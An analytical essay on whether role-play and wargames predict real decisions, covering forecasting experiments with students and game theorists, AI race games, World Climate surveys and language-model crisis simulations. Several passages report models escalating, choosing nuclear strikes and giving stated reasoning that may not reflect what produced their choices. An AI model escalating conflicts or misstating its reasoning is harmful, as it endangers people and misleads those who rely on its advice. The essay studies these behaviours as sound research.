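Weighting each result by its probability gives the plan a 40 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8). Officials who played only one version would think the plan was hopeless after the fast one or fine after the gradual one. All three results together would show them how much the plan depends on slow progress. If the forecasters changed their dates again, officials could update the middle column without replaying anything.

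Filling in the right-hand column would take many games, and even then a plan's success rate among players would be only a rough guide to its success rate in a real government. The organisers might do better to look for the slowest pace of AI progress at which the plan still fails. This would take fewer games and give officials a definite claim to check against the evidence.

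## Experiments that scored role-play as prediction

A plan's success rate among players is a useful guide only if players choose roughly as the real parties would. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used real conflicts to test whether they do. Students who acted out the parties matched the real parties' decision about 60 per cent of the time. Specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, predicted it about 30 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

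### How the experiments worked

A 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq, one of eight conflicts in Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), illustrates the method. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and started to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them to a meeting. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam as it had threatened, or Syria could release more water, which it did.

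Green wrote a description that stopped at the meeting, disguised the names and listed the possible decisions. He gave the same material to three kinds of forecaster. Some students read it and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same, using whatever approach they liked. Other students acted out the conflict.

In Green's (2002) experiments, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, each student read a description of one character and kept that role throughout. In a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, a group had two players for management, two for the union and one mediator. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Most groups played for 30 to 60 minutes, then matched their decision to one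 on the list of possible decisions. That decision counted as the group's forecast. Green later called this method simulated interaction.

Recruiting the game theorists was harder. Green emailed 558 of them, and 21 sent back predictions. Half of the 21 had more than six years' experience, and all knew that he would publish their names, so they had some reason to try.

### What the forecasters got right

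On average across the six conflicts in the 2002 study, the unaided students got 28 per cent of their 207 forecasts right, the game theorists 37 per cent of 99, and the role-players 64 per cent of 158. Guessing would have scored 27 per cent.

The game theorists outscored the students only because of one case, in which a drug company's board decides what to do about one of its products. On that case, the game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time and the role-players 76 per cent. The case had no opposing side, because nobody played the consumers or the regulator, so Armstrong (2002) removed it in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. Without it, the game theorists scored 28 per cent and the role-players 61 per cent.

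For the 2005 study, Green dropped the drug case too and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. He and Armstrong also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, mostly academics and students, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 30 per cent for unaided students, 40 per cent for role-play and 50 per cent for game theorists. Managers may also trust experts more than role-play, and one New Zealand electricity company ignored a role-play by its own executives that turned out to be right.

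The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in each of the eight conflicts.

| Conflict | What was at stake | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | State support for Dutch artists | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| 55% Pay Plan | A strike by American football players | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Distribution Channel | Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
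| Telco Takeover | One telephone company's bid for another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Zenith Investment | Buying new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Personal Grievance | One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water Dispute | The dam on the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses Dispute | Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages rest on 354 forecasts by unaided students, 101 by game theorists and 105 by role-play groups.

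Green compares two methods by the percentage of one's error that the other removes. In Distribution Channel, the game theorists were wrong 77 per cent of the time and the role-players 25 per cent, so role-play reduced the error by (77 − 25) / 77, or 68 per cent. This measure accounts for how much room there was to improve. In Water Dispute, the game theorists were wrong only 25 per cent of the time, so role-play's gain of 15 percentage points removed 60 per cent of their error. The average reduction across the eight conflicts was 47 per cent.

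A forecast can miss the exact decision and still be useful. In Artists' Protest, the government gave in to the artists' demands. Only 4 of the 14 role-play groups reached that outcome, but 13 reached it or something close, so a minister who had watched them would have expected to make concessions. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option on the lists would have been as a forecast. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' forecasts averaged 4.3, while random choices would have averaged 4.1.

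### Why ten groups are better than one

A single role-play still predicts the wrong decision nearly four times in ten. Green correctly predicted seven of the eight conflicts when he used the most common decision among all the groups that had played each one.

Pooling works because the groups that are wrong often pick different wrong answers. The right decision has to be more popular than each wrong one, but it doesn't need a majority. Four of the ten groups got Telco Takeover right, which was enough because the other six were split among the wrong answers.

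Suppose each group has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the right decision and is otherwise equally likely to reach any of three wrong ones. If ten groups play independently, the right decision will be the most common one about 91 per cent of the time.

Pooling more forecasts doesn't help if most of them are wrong in the same way. Pooled role-plays gave the wrong forecast in only one conflict, Artists' Protest, where the most common outcome was a milder concession than the real one. The game theorists' pooled forecasts were right in only three of eight conflicts. In Zenith Investment, more than half of the game theorists predicted that the company would buy no new steel plants, but it bought two, and asking more of them would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain.

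The share of role-play groups that reach an outcome can also serve as a rough estimate of its probability. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. People judging unaided put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, and 42 per cent of the role-plays ended that way. The contract was cancelled, so both methods favoured the wrong outcome. But the role-play forecast was closer, with a Brier score of 0.34 against 0.77, and a 42 per cent risk is high enough that a sensible negotiator would prepare for it.

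Few AI exercises produce results that can be pooled in this way. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising started from a similar position, but by the second turn each group faced a different situation. Results from RAND's crisis scenarios are easier to pool because every group hears the same opening. Repeating an exercise needn't be expensive. Green estimates that writing a good description of a dispute takes an expert about 40 hours, while each student role-play costs about as much as one more hour of the expert's time, so playing a dispute ten times would cost only about a fifth more than playing it once. Researchers have also given the roles in crisis games to language models, which makes repetition even cheaper.

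### Imagining the other side

*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the common advice to negotiators to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Participants thought through how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predicted the decisions. Students of organisational behaviour were right in 33 per cent of 107 forecasts, and postgraduates at a naval school, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right in 31 per cent of 101. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Groups of novices who instead acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

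A likely explanation is that each side in a conflict keeps reacting to the other. Someone trying to predict the nurses' dispute alone has to guess the union's demand, the managers' answer, how angry that answer makes the union, and so on, with each guess depending on the one before. She may also assume both sides are about as reasonable as she is. In a role-play, the person playing the manager doesn't have to guess whether the union will refuse, because the people playing the union give their own answer.

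Real parties' positions also bias their judgment. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995), who gave all participants the same papers about a legal dispute but told half that they represented the complainant and half that they represented the defendant. The two groups gave different estimates of a fair judgment. Role-players who have taken a side may develop this bias themselves, whereas a neutral forecaster has to estimate its size.

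Role-players also talk to other people and may spend longer on the problem, and either might explain their accuracy better than interaction between opponents does. Two results count against these explanations. Game theorists who took longer were no more accurate. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also found that experts who worked together did about as well as those who worked alone. A cleaner test would compare groups that had an opponent with groups whose members all had roles on the same side and discussed the case for an hour.

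The drug company case is the closest to that test. All the players were board members with a common purpose, and they still got 76 per cent right, compared with 34 per cent for people judging unaided. Role-playing among colleagues may therefore help to predict what one's own side will do, but this is a single, unusual case.

In RAND's "Day After" sessions, all the players are on the American side. Their advice could be a fair guide to what American officials would recommend. But because nobody plays Beijing, their views about how Beijing would respond are much closer to role thinking, which did little better than guessing. In Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, somebody does play China.

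### Objections to the experiments

Luck is an unlikely explanation for role-play's lead, even with only eight conflicts. If role-play and game theorists were equally good, role-play would come out ahead in all eight about once in 256 tries (½⁸). Armstrong also took the five conflicts in the 2002 study that had opposing sides and removed each in turn, and the reduction in error stayed between 42 and 54 per cent.

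Neither calculation shows that the conflicts are typical. Green chose them partly because he could find information about them, and he accepts that he can't show they represent conflicts in general. In a later paper, Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that a single well-chosen example can show that a theory's predictions fail. By that standard, eight conflicts are enough to refute the belief that game theorists will reliably do better than students in a role-play, though too few to guarantee a 62 per cent success rate in the next dispute.

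The choice of conflicts could also have been unfair to game theory. The 2002 study drew several commentaries, including Wright's *Game theory, game theorists, university students, role-playing and forecasting ability* (2002). Two others, by Paul Goodwin and by Erev, Roth and colleagues (*Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, 2002), suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. Green added the three new conflicts in response. Game theorists averaged 39 per cent on these, up from 26 per cent on the old ones, but role-play still did better, scoring 63 per cent on the new conflicts.

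Green's experiments may not have tested game theory properly. He found no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model of a conflict, and six of those he invited declined because they thought the theory unsuitable for the task. Green replies that he wanted to know what a manager would get by asking game theorists for help. That is a reasonable question, but a government planning for AI is more likely to ask people who know the subject, so comparing role-play with ordinary experts matters more.

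Green and Armstrong (2007) found that role-play's lead over experts narrows when the experts follow a good procedure. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time. When experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was and noted how it had ended, forecasts derived from their lists were right 46 per cent of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two such conflicts and had direct experience of the closest, the figure was 60 per cent, about the same as for role-play. Where good precedents exist, a few well-chosen experts may therefore predict as well as students role-playing the conflict. Disputes over advanced AI have few close precedents, and few people have direct experience of those, so role-play may be more useful there.

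Except in the football and nursing disputes, the lists of options were compiled after the conflict was over, when the answer was known. This didn't necessarily favour role-play, since all the forecasters saw the same list, but it made the task easier than real forecasting, in which the eventual decision may not be on any list. The options also didn't always fit the outcome well. In Personal Grievance, two or perhaps three of the four could pass as partly right. For three of the eight conflicts, most of Green's five raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened.

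Armstrong also had a stake in the result. He had studied role-play since the 1970s, and three-quarters of the role-play forecasts in the 2002 study came from his earlier work. He expected reviewers to reject Green's paper because its findings were unwelcome, so with the editor's permission he told Green in advance that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept it, provided Green responded reasonably to substantive criticism. He then defended the paper in a commentary in the same journal. After the attacks of September 2001, Armstrong wrote an article for a general audience recommending role-play for predicting how other countries would respond in the war on terrorism. He also suggested that it might have helped Britain and Argentina avoid fighting over the Falkland Islands.

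The numbers may still be right. Green published his materials, and an organiser who wants role-play to win can't easily make a group of students settle on the right pay deal. But enthusiasm can affect how someone briefs the players, writes the description or decides which option counts as correct. A success by researchers who expected role-play to fail would therefore be stronger evidence than another by its advocates. Armstrong said it would be useful for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work, and Green made the same request in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), his reply to the commentators.

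### What carries over to AI

Some of the results are encouraging for AI exercises whose players are unlike the people they play, such as Intelligence Rising, which relied heavily on students and on Westerners playing China. *Role Playing* (Armstrong 2001) advises that players be somewhat similar to the people they represent, but Green's players were mostly students too, and they did well as steel executives and union negotiators. In one session of Zenith Investment, he gave the part of chairman to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial parts to those good with numbers. Five of the eight groups cast this way got the right answer, as did five of the nine with randomly assigned roles. Students playing two military dictatorships also got Water Dispute right nine times in ten, though that conflict was easy for the game theorists too.

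The experiments are much less informative about the rest of a typical AI game. Green's groups had no adjudicator, and he scored only the decision, so his results don't support the game's rulings and dice rolls. His players also had no points to win, unlike the teams in Intelligence Rising.

The conflicts in these experiments were short, and most depended on one decision. A game covering ten years contains many decisions, so errors compound, as they do along the plot of *AI 2027*. A group that predicted each decision correctly 62 per cent of the time would get five in a row right only about 9 per cent of the time. Organisers could reduce these errors by running ten groups, stopping after each decision and restarting all ten from the most common choice. This would be slower and less exciting than an ordinary game.

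The parties in Green's experiments were also people with recognisable aims. A student can play a union leader because she roughly understands what union leaders want. Success at playing nurses and football players gives little reason to trust a person's portrayal of an AI, such as the one in the AI Futures exercise.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they didn't test whether role-play can predict when something will happen. The students playing Iraq and Syria were told that Syria's dam was already there and the river was falling, so they had to predict only how the two governments would respond, not when Syria would finish the dam. Role-play may similarly predict how governments and companies respond to an AI advance once someone has described it, but acting out the response can't show when the advance will come. The experiments therefore didn't measure anything that bears on the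 technical half of the gradual-progress assumption.

The experiments also cover only part of the institutional half. Green scored which decision the parties reached and ignored how long they took to reach it. Students could settle in 45 minutes a dispute that had taken the real parties months. Suppose ten groups play a government facing a dangerous new AI system, and eight of them decide to require a licence. That would be decent evidence that a real government would choose licensing, but no evidence that the licence would be in force in time.

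An organiser could still test AI role-play in the way Green tested role-play of other conflicts. Well-known past AI disputes would make poor material because players would recognise them, and Green excluded anyone who correctly identified a conflict. Unresolved conflicts, on which he wanted more research, suit AI better. The organiser could pick a decision that a government has to make within the next year, such as whether to extend a licensing law to a new class of systems, and write down the options before anyone knows the outcome. Ten groups would play it, with separate players for the government, the companies and a rival state, while a panel of experts made its own forecasts from the same description. To test whether role-play predicts the timing of a decision as well as its content, the options would need dates, such as a law in force by June, a law in force later, and no law. The organiser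 would then have to write parliamentary recesses, consultations and court challenges into the players' calendar, because these slow governments down and an hour of acting would otherwise leave most of them out.

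## Crisis games with human experts and with language models

Green's role-plays had hardly any rules, so their results came mostly from the players. In a crisis game or an AI race game, the result also depends on the designer's rules. To separate the effects of players and rules, researchers have to change one while keeping the other the same. They have begun to do this both ways with large language models, which can play the same game hundreds of times.

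*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a single language model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs from each of three openings: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral opening with no crisis.

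Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at first, even from the neutral opening, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. All tended to build up their armed forces. The models with safety training rarely chose nuclear strikes. Strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral game, and GPT-4 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

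Countries had conflicting goals even in the neutral opening, because the designers had told some to overturn the world order and others to defend it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study enough how the models behave without such goals.

Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral game with one small model. They added fewer than 50 words asking each country to think privately about de-escalation, and the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but results from one model are weak support for that conclusion. They also didn't measure whether the countries that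 escalated less achieved their aims.

### The same crisis with people in it

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same crisis game with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and with three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The teams advise the US president during a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group, whose commander wants to switch on a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself.

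In the first move, teams recommended when the ships should fire and how much to leave to the AI. The researchers randomly told teams that the system assessed threats with either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. They also varied the crew's training. In the second move, the president has used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese militia members. The researchers randomly assigned whether China then tries to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or calls for calm.

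China's behaviour changed the experts' advice, but the AI's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. That should worry anyone who expects officials to trust an AI weapon only as far as it is reliable. But the sample was small, at 48 teams. If 24 teams heard each accuracy figure and about half would normally choose a given option, only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more could be distinguished from chance.

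GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same overall pattern as the experts, while GPT-3.5's choices also varied with the crew's training. Agreement was weaker for individual actions. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models were no closer to the experts on this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and later to increase weapons production.

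The language models differed from the human experts more in their discussions than in their decisions. Each model wrote a conversation among six advisers, who mostly made short statements and agreed with one another in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the actions chosen. This is a serious weakness in a role-play, which depends on people in different roles, such as a general and a diplomat, wanting different things.

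The available actions also affected how aggressive all players appeared. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory, while gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo counted as aggressive. A team that chose diplomacy, intelligence and deterrence would therefore be classified as aggressive on balance. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players.

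### Rules that reward the higher move

Nobody played China in that experiment, and the first move didn't affect the second. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. By Payne's count, 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear use. The true figure may be a little lower, because he counts every choice above a certain level, and two of those options are threats rather than strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions.

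The rules gave the models little reason to make concessions. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession while its rival stood firm lost territory, and no ending counted as a win for both. The written scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another, whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

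The length of the games also raises the headline figure for nuclear use. The games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices by the two sides combined. If each choice had just a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. At the same rate per choice, halving the length of the games would lower that to about 81 per cent.

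Another rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. A side reached full nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war. In the third, Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

The outcome still depended on which models played. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Under the same rules, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. These results come from one game per pairing, but the difference is large.

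GPT-5.2 also behaved differently across scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and he accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

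### When the players set their own goals

Wargamers writing in War on the Rocks expected similar escalation from their own AI players but didn't see it at first. In their game, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The wargamers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

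The wargamers suggest that a game's goals, rather than the models' dispositions, cause escalation. They contrast this with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's argument that models learn from writing with a lot about coercion and deterrence and little about de-escalation. The wargamers admit that a few runs of three versions aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

One reason is chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each of its questions to eight models five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Suppose that three runs of a game without an objective stay peaceful and three runs with an objective turn nuclear. Even if the objective made no difference and three of the six runs were going to turn nuclear anyway, there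 would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were the runs with the objective.

More runs of the same three versions wouldn't explain the difference from Payne's results, because the wargamers had left out both his set goals and his menu. A model's disposition may also appear only when it has a goal to pursue, as in these invented rates of nuclear use:

| | No set goal | Told to settle the dispute on its own terms |
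|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 90% |
| Model B | 0% | 10% |

The goal and the model both contribute to the result, so an experiment that varies only one of them gives a partial explanation. Someone who tested only model A would attribute the result to the goal, while someone who tested both models only with the goal would attribute it to model A. Separating the causes requires testing every combination. Three models, two kinds of goal and two kinds of move give twelve combinations, or 360 games at 30 runs each.

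### How rules can produce an AI race

Games about AI competition have the same problem. Suppose two companies each decide once whether to race or hold back. The first to build advanced AI scores 1 if the system is safe, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Every other result scores 0. If both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. The table gives a player's average score.

| Player's choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
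|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Racing scores better whatever the rival does, so players who want to win will race whether they are cautious or reckless. An observer can therefore conclude from their choice only that they understood the rules.

If one rule is changed so that both companies score 0.8 when neither builds the system, a player should hold back if she thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that her rival will too. Players who trust each other will then behave differently from players who don't, so a race becomes evidence about the players. Intelligence Rising is closer to the first version because it has no win condition for agreeing to build nothing.

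A menu can have a similar effect. If it lists six ways to speed up research and one way to slow it down, players who pick at random will mostly speed up, and players who want to negotiate an inspection scheme may find no option for it. Jensen and colleagues checked for this problem by rerunning some of their questions with "None of the above" added. Letting players describe their own moves avoids the problem but gives the adjudicator more power.

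*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which language models play two to five companies, each choosing between slow, safe development and faster development that risks losing the final reward. Doing the arithmetic for the models or changing their answer format could alter their later moves, even though the rules stayed the same.

### Changing one rule at a time

An organiser can test how a rule affects players' decisions by running the same game many times, changing only that rule between versions, and assigning players to the versions at random. Lamparth and colleagues varied facts in the scenario this way, and an organiser could vary a win condition.

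Testing whether a rule change affects racing takes many people and hours when the players are human. If teams raced in 90 per cent of games under the usual rules and in 60 per cent when the rules rewarded restraint, organisers would need about 32 games of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At ten players and four hours per game, this would take 640 people and 2,560 hours of their time. If the rule change only reduced racing from 50 to 40 per cent of games, organisers would need nearly 390 games of each version. The designers of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 games.

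The same people can't play both versions of a game without being influenced by what they learned from the first. Facilitators also have to make consistent rulings, or the effect of changing facilitators could be mistaken for the effect of a rule. The War on the Rocks wargamers think controlling for everything that varies between human games would take too many experiments even for a well-funded programme. They also report that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed don't adequately measure statistical significance or include enough control games.

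Organisers could save money by simulating a single decision instead of ten years. They could also use students for most of the games, since Green's students predicted real decisions fairly well, and use officials only for a smaller check.

### Language models as stand-ins for officials

Language models could make these experiments practical. According to the War on the Rocks wargamers, AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human players take months to complete dozens. AI players also leave a much fuller record. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of stated reasoning, although the reasons a model states may not be what produced its choice.

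Even with language models as players, there are limits to how many crisis games researchers can run. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, planned 3,840 games across eight models, four conditions, three languages, two arrangements of roles and twenty repetitions, but the researchers didn't complete the study at full scale. They also warn that "Denmark" in the paper refers to a model prompted to play Denmark, and they make no claim about the real country.

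The main objection is that nobody knows how closely a model resembles the officials it replaces. Running a model many times can't settle this, because every run shares the same biases. Using several models helps show how much the choice of model matters. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 23 per cent for another. But averaging eight models doesn't necessarily bring the result any closer to what a human cabinet would choose.

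Models can also react to things that probably wouldn't sway an official. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of the prompt in a nuclear game. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A model that behaves the same way whether it is playing a pacifist or a sociopath is also a poor substitute for a cabinet whose members disagree.

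The broad agreement that Lamparth and colleagues found between models and experts is the best evidence for using models in place of human players, but it comes from one scenario and from models that are now several generations old. Newer models might hold better discussions and still make different choices from people. Each new model would need its own comparison with human players, which would reduce the savings from using models.

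Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by AI reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. The wargamers agree, but they expect people to make future decisions with AI advisers, which makes the models' behaviour worth studying in itself. If ministers in an exercise set in 2030 never consult an AI, the exercise may omit part of how decisions will be made by then.

When the question is about human officials, language models are best used to choose which rules to test on people. An organiser could run an AI race game with several models, changing the win condition, the menu of options and the deadline one at a time. If every model stopped racing when the game rewarded restraint, that rule would be a good candidate for 64 games with human players. If the rule made no difference to any model, people might still respond to it, so the organiser would have reason to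 test other rules first but not to drop it.

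## Whether players change their minds and their decisions

Experiments with language models can show how a rule affects what players do during a game. An exercise for decision-makers should also affect what they believe and decide afterwards. Organisers of AI exercises have published almost no surveys that compare players' beliefs before and after play. The best-measured comparable exercise is World Climate, a role-play of United Nations climate negotiations with more than 42,000 players between August 2015 and May 2018. Players' survey answers changed after the exercise, mostly by small amounts.

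### World Climate

Players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. The facilitator plays the UN Secretary-General and asks them to keep warming well below 2°C by 2100. Each delegation decides when its emissions will peak and how fast they will then fall, what it will do about forests, and how much money it will give to or request from a climate fund. The facilitator enters these pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model of the climate, which calculates the result in about a second. In the developers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, so the delegations negotiate again.

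Many first-round agreements let global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. Players expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to fall too, but in the model it keeps rising. Emissions are about twice what plants and oceans remove. If the world emits 10 units a year and nature removes 5, the air still gains 4 units a year after emissions are cut to 9. The facilitator compares this to a bath that keeps filling as long as the tap runs faster than the drain.

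This comes close to a proper test of an assumption, because players watch a plan based on a mistaken belief fail, and a survey records whether they give up the belief. The correct answer also follows from simple arithmetic, so one can check whether players who changed their minds moved towards it.

For *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed players in 39 sessions in eight countries. Players answered the surveys from a few minutes to several days before and after play, and the researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.3 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

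| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowing that people are the main cause | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

An effect size of 0.38 means that the average player left feeling more urgency than roughly 65 per cent of players had felt on arrival. The result in the first row is the most impressive, because even well-educated adults find this kind of build-up hard to understand, although about half the players still got it wrong afterwards.

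Players who began with little sense of urgency changed much more. The lowest third rose from 0.59 to 0.69, an effect size of 0.86, while the highest third barely moved. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that the exercise works for people who start out less engaged. That is probably true, but the method exaggerates the difference, because some people score low only because they feel indifferent that day and would score higher the next time without playing.

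Only 42 per cent of the study's 2,042 participants were new to the exercise and returned two sufficiently complete surveys that the researchers could match. If none of the others changed, the average gain in urgency across all participants would be about 0.02 instead of 0.05. That assumption is pessimistic, and gains were similar in sessions with high and low response rates. They were also similar among players whose course required them to take part, so volunteering doesn't explain the result. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as the others.

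The larger gap is the lack of a control group. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change came from playing a delegate, how much from the computer model, and how much from the facilitator's slides on rising seas. The first survey may also have drawn people's attention to the topics it covered. Landmann (2024) tested a related climate model, En-ROADS, without role-play and with a control group. Using the model changed people's beliefs about the effect of measures such as carbon pricing, so at least part of what players learn in these exercises may not depend on the negotiation.

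The 2018 survey also measured only what people intended to do. Later studies followed some participants for longer, with mixed rigour. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* describes interviews with 12 students between two weeks and nine months after they played. The researchers invited only the students whose sense of urgency had grown most, so the interviews can help explain how a strong effect lasts but not how common it is. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) examines a different role-play built around En-ROADS. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), many participants said it had led them to act, with effects lasting for months. But Climate Interactive helped develop the exercise, and people who enjoyed a workshop may credit it with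 things they would have done anyway.

*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) found that participants gained knowledge and a stronger sense that they could do something. They included members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives, according to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026). Some sessions were workshops and others were role-plays, so the result shows that leaders can learn from a simulation, but not that they need to play a role in it.

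### Measuring beliefs about AI

The designers of Intelligence Rising have the impression that their game changes players' beliefs considerably. CSER has said that the game's evaluation includes surveys before and after play, which could test this impression, and that publications based on the evaluation would appear "shortly". In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still cited an evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, and it doesn't appear to have come out since. For now, the main evidence is the facilitators' impressions, which may overstate the effect because facilitators hear most from the players who were most affected.

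A survey at a public lecture, rather than a role-play, shows what such an evaluation could measure. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

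*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the event's audience. Before and after the event, people said how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

The average answer rose by about 6 points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer twice. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but people chose from seven ranges, so it could only move in large steps. Reporting the share who moved in each direction, as Kestin and Soares do, shows the change much more clearly than the median alone.

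They also asked how much people already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers should change their minds most whether the arguments are good or bad, because experts have already heard the good arguments and know more of the replies to the bad ones. The survey can't distinguish these two explanations.

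People also became more confident in their answers, especially those with little prior familiarity with the topic. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker with a weak case might have the same effect, and an hour is a short time in which to become confident about humanity's future. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

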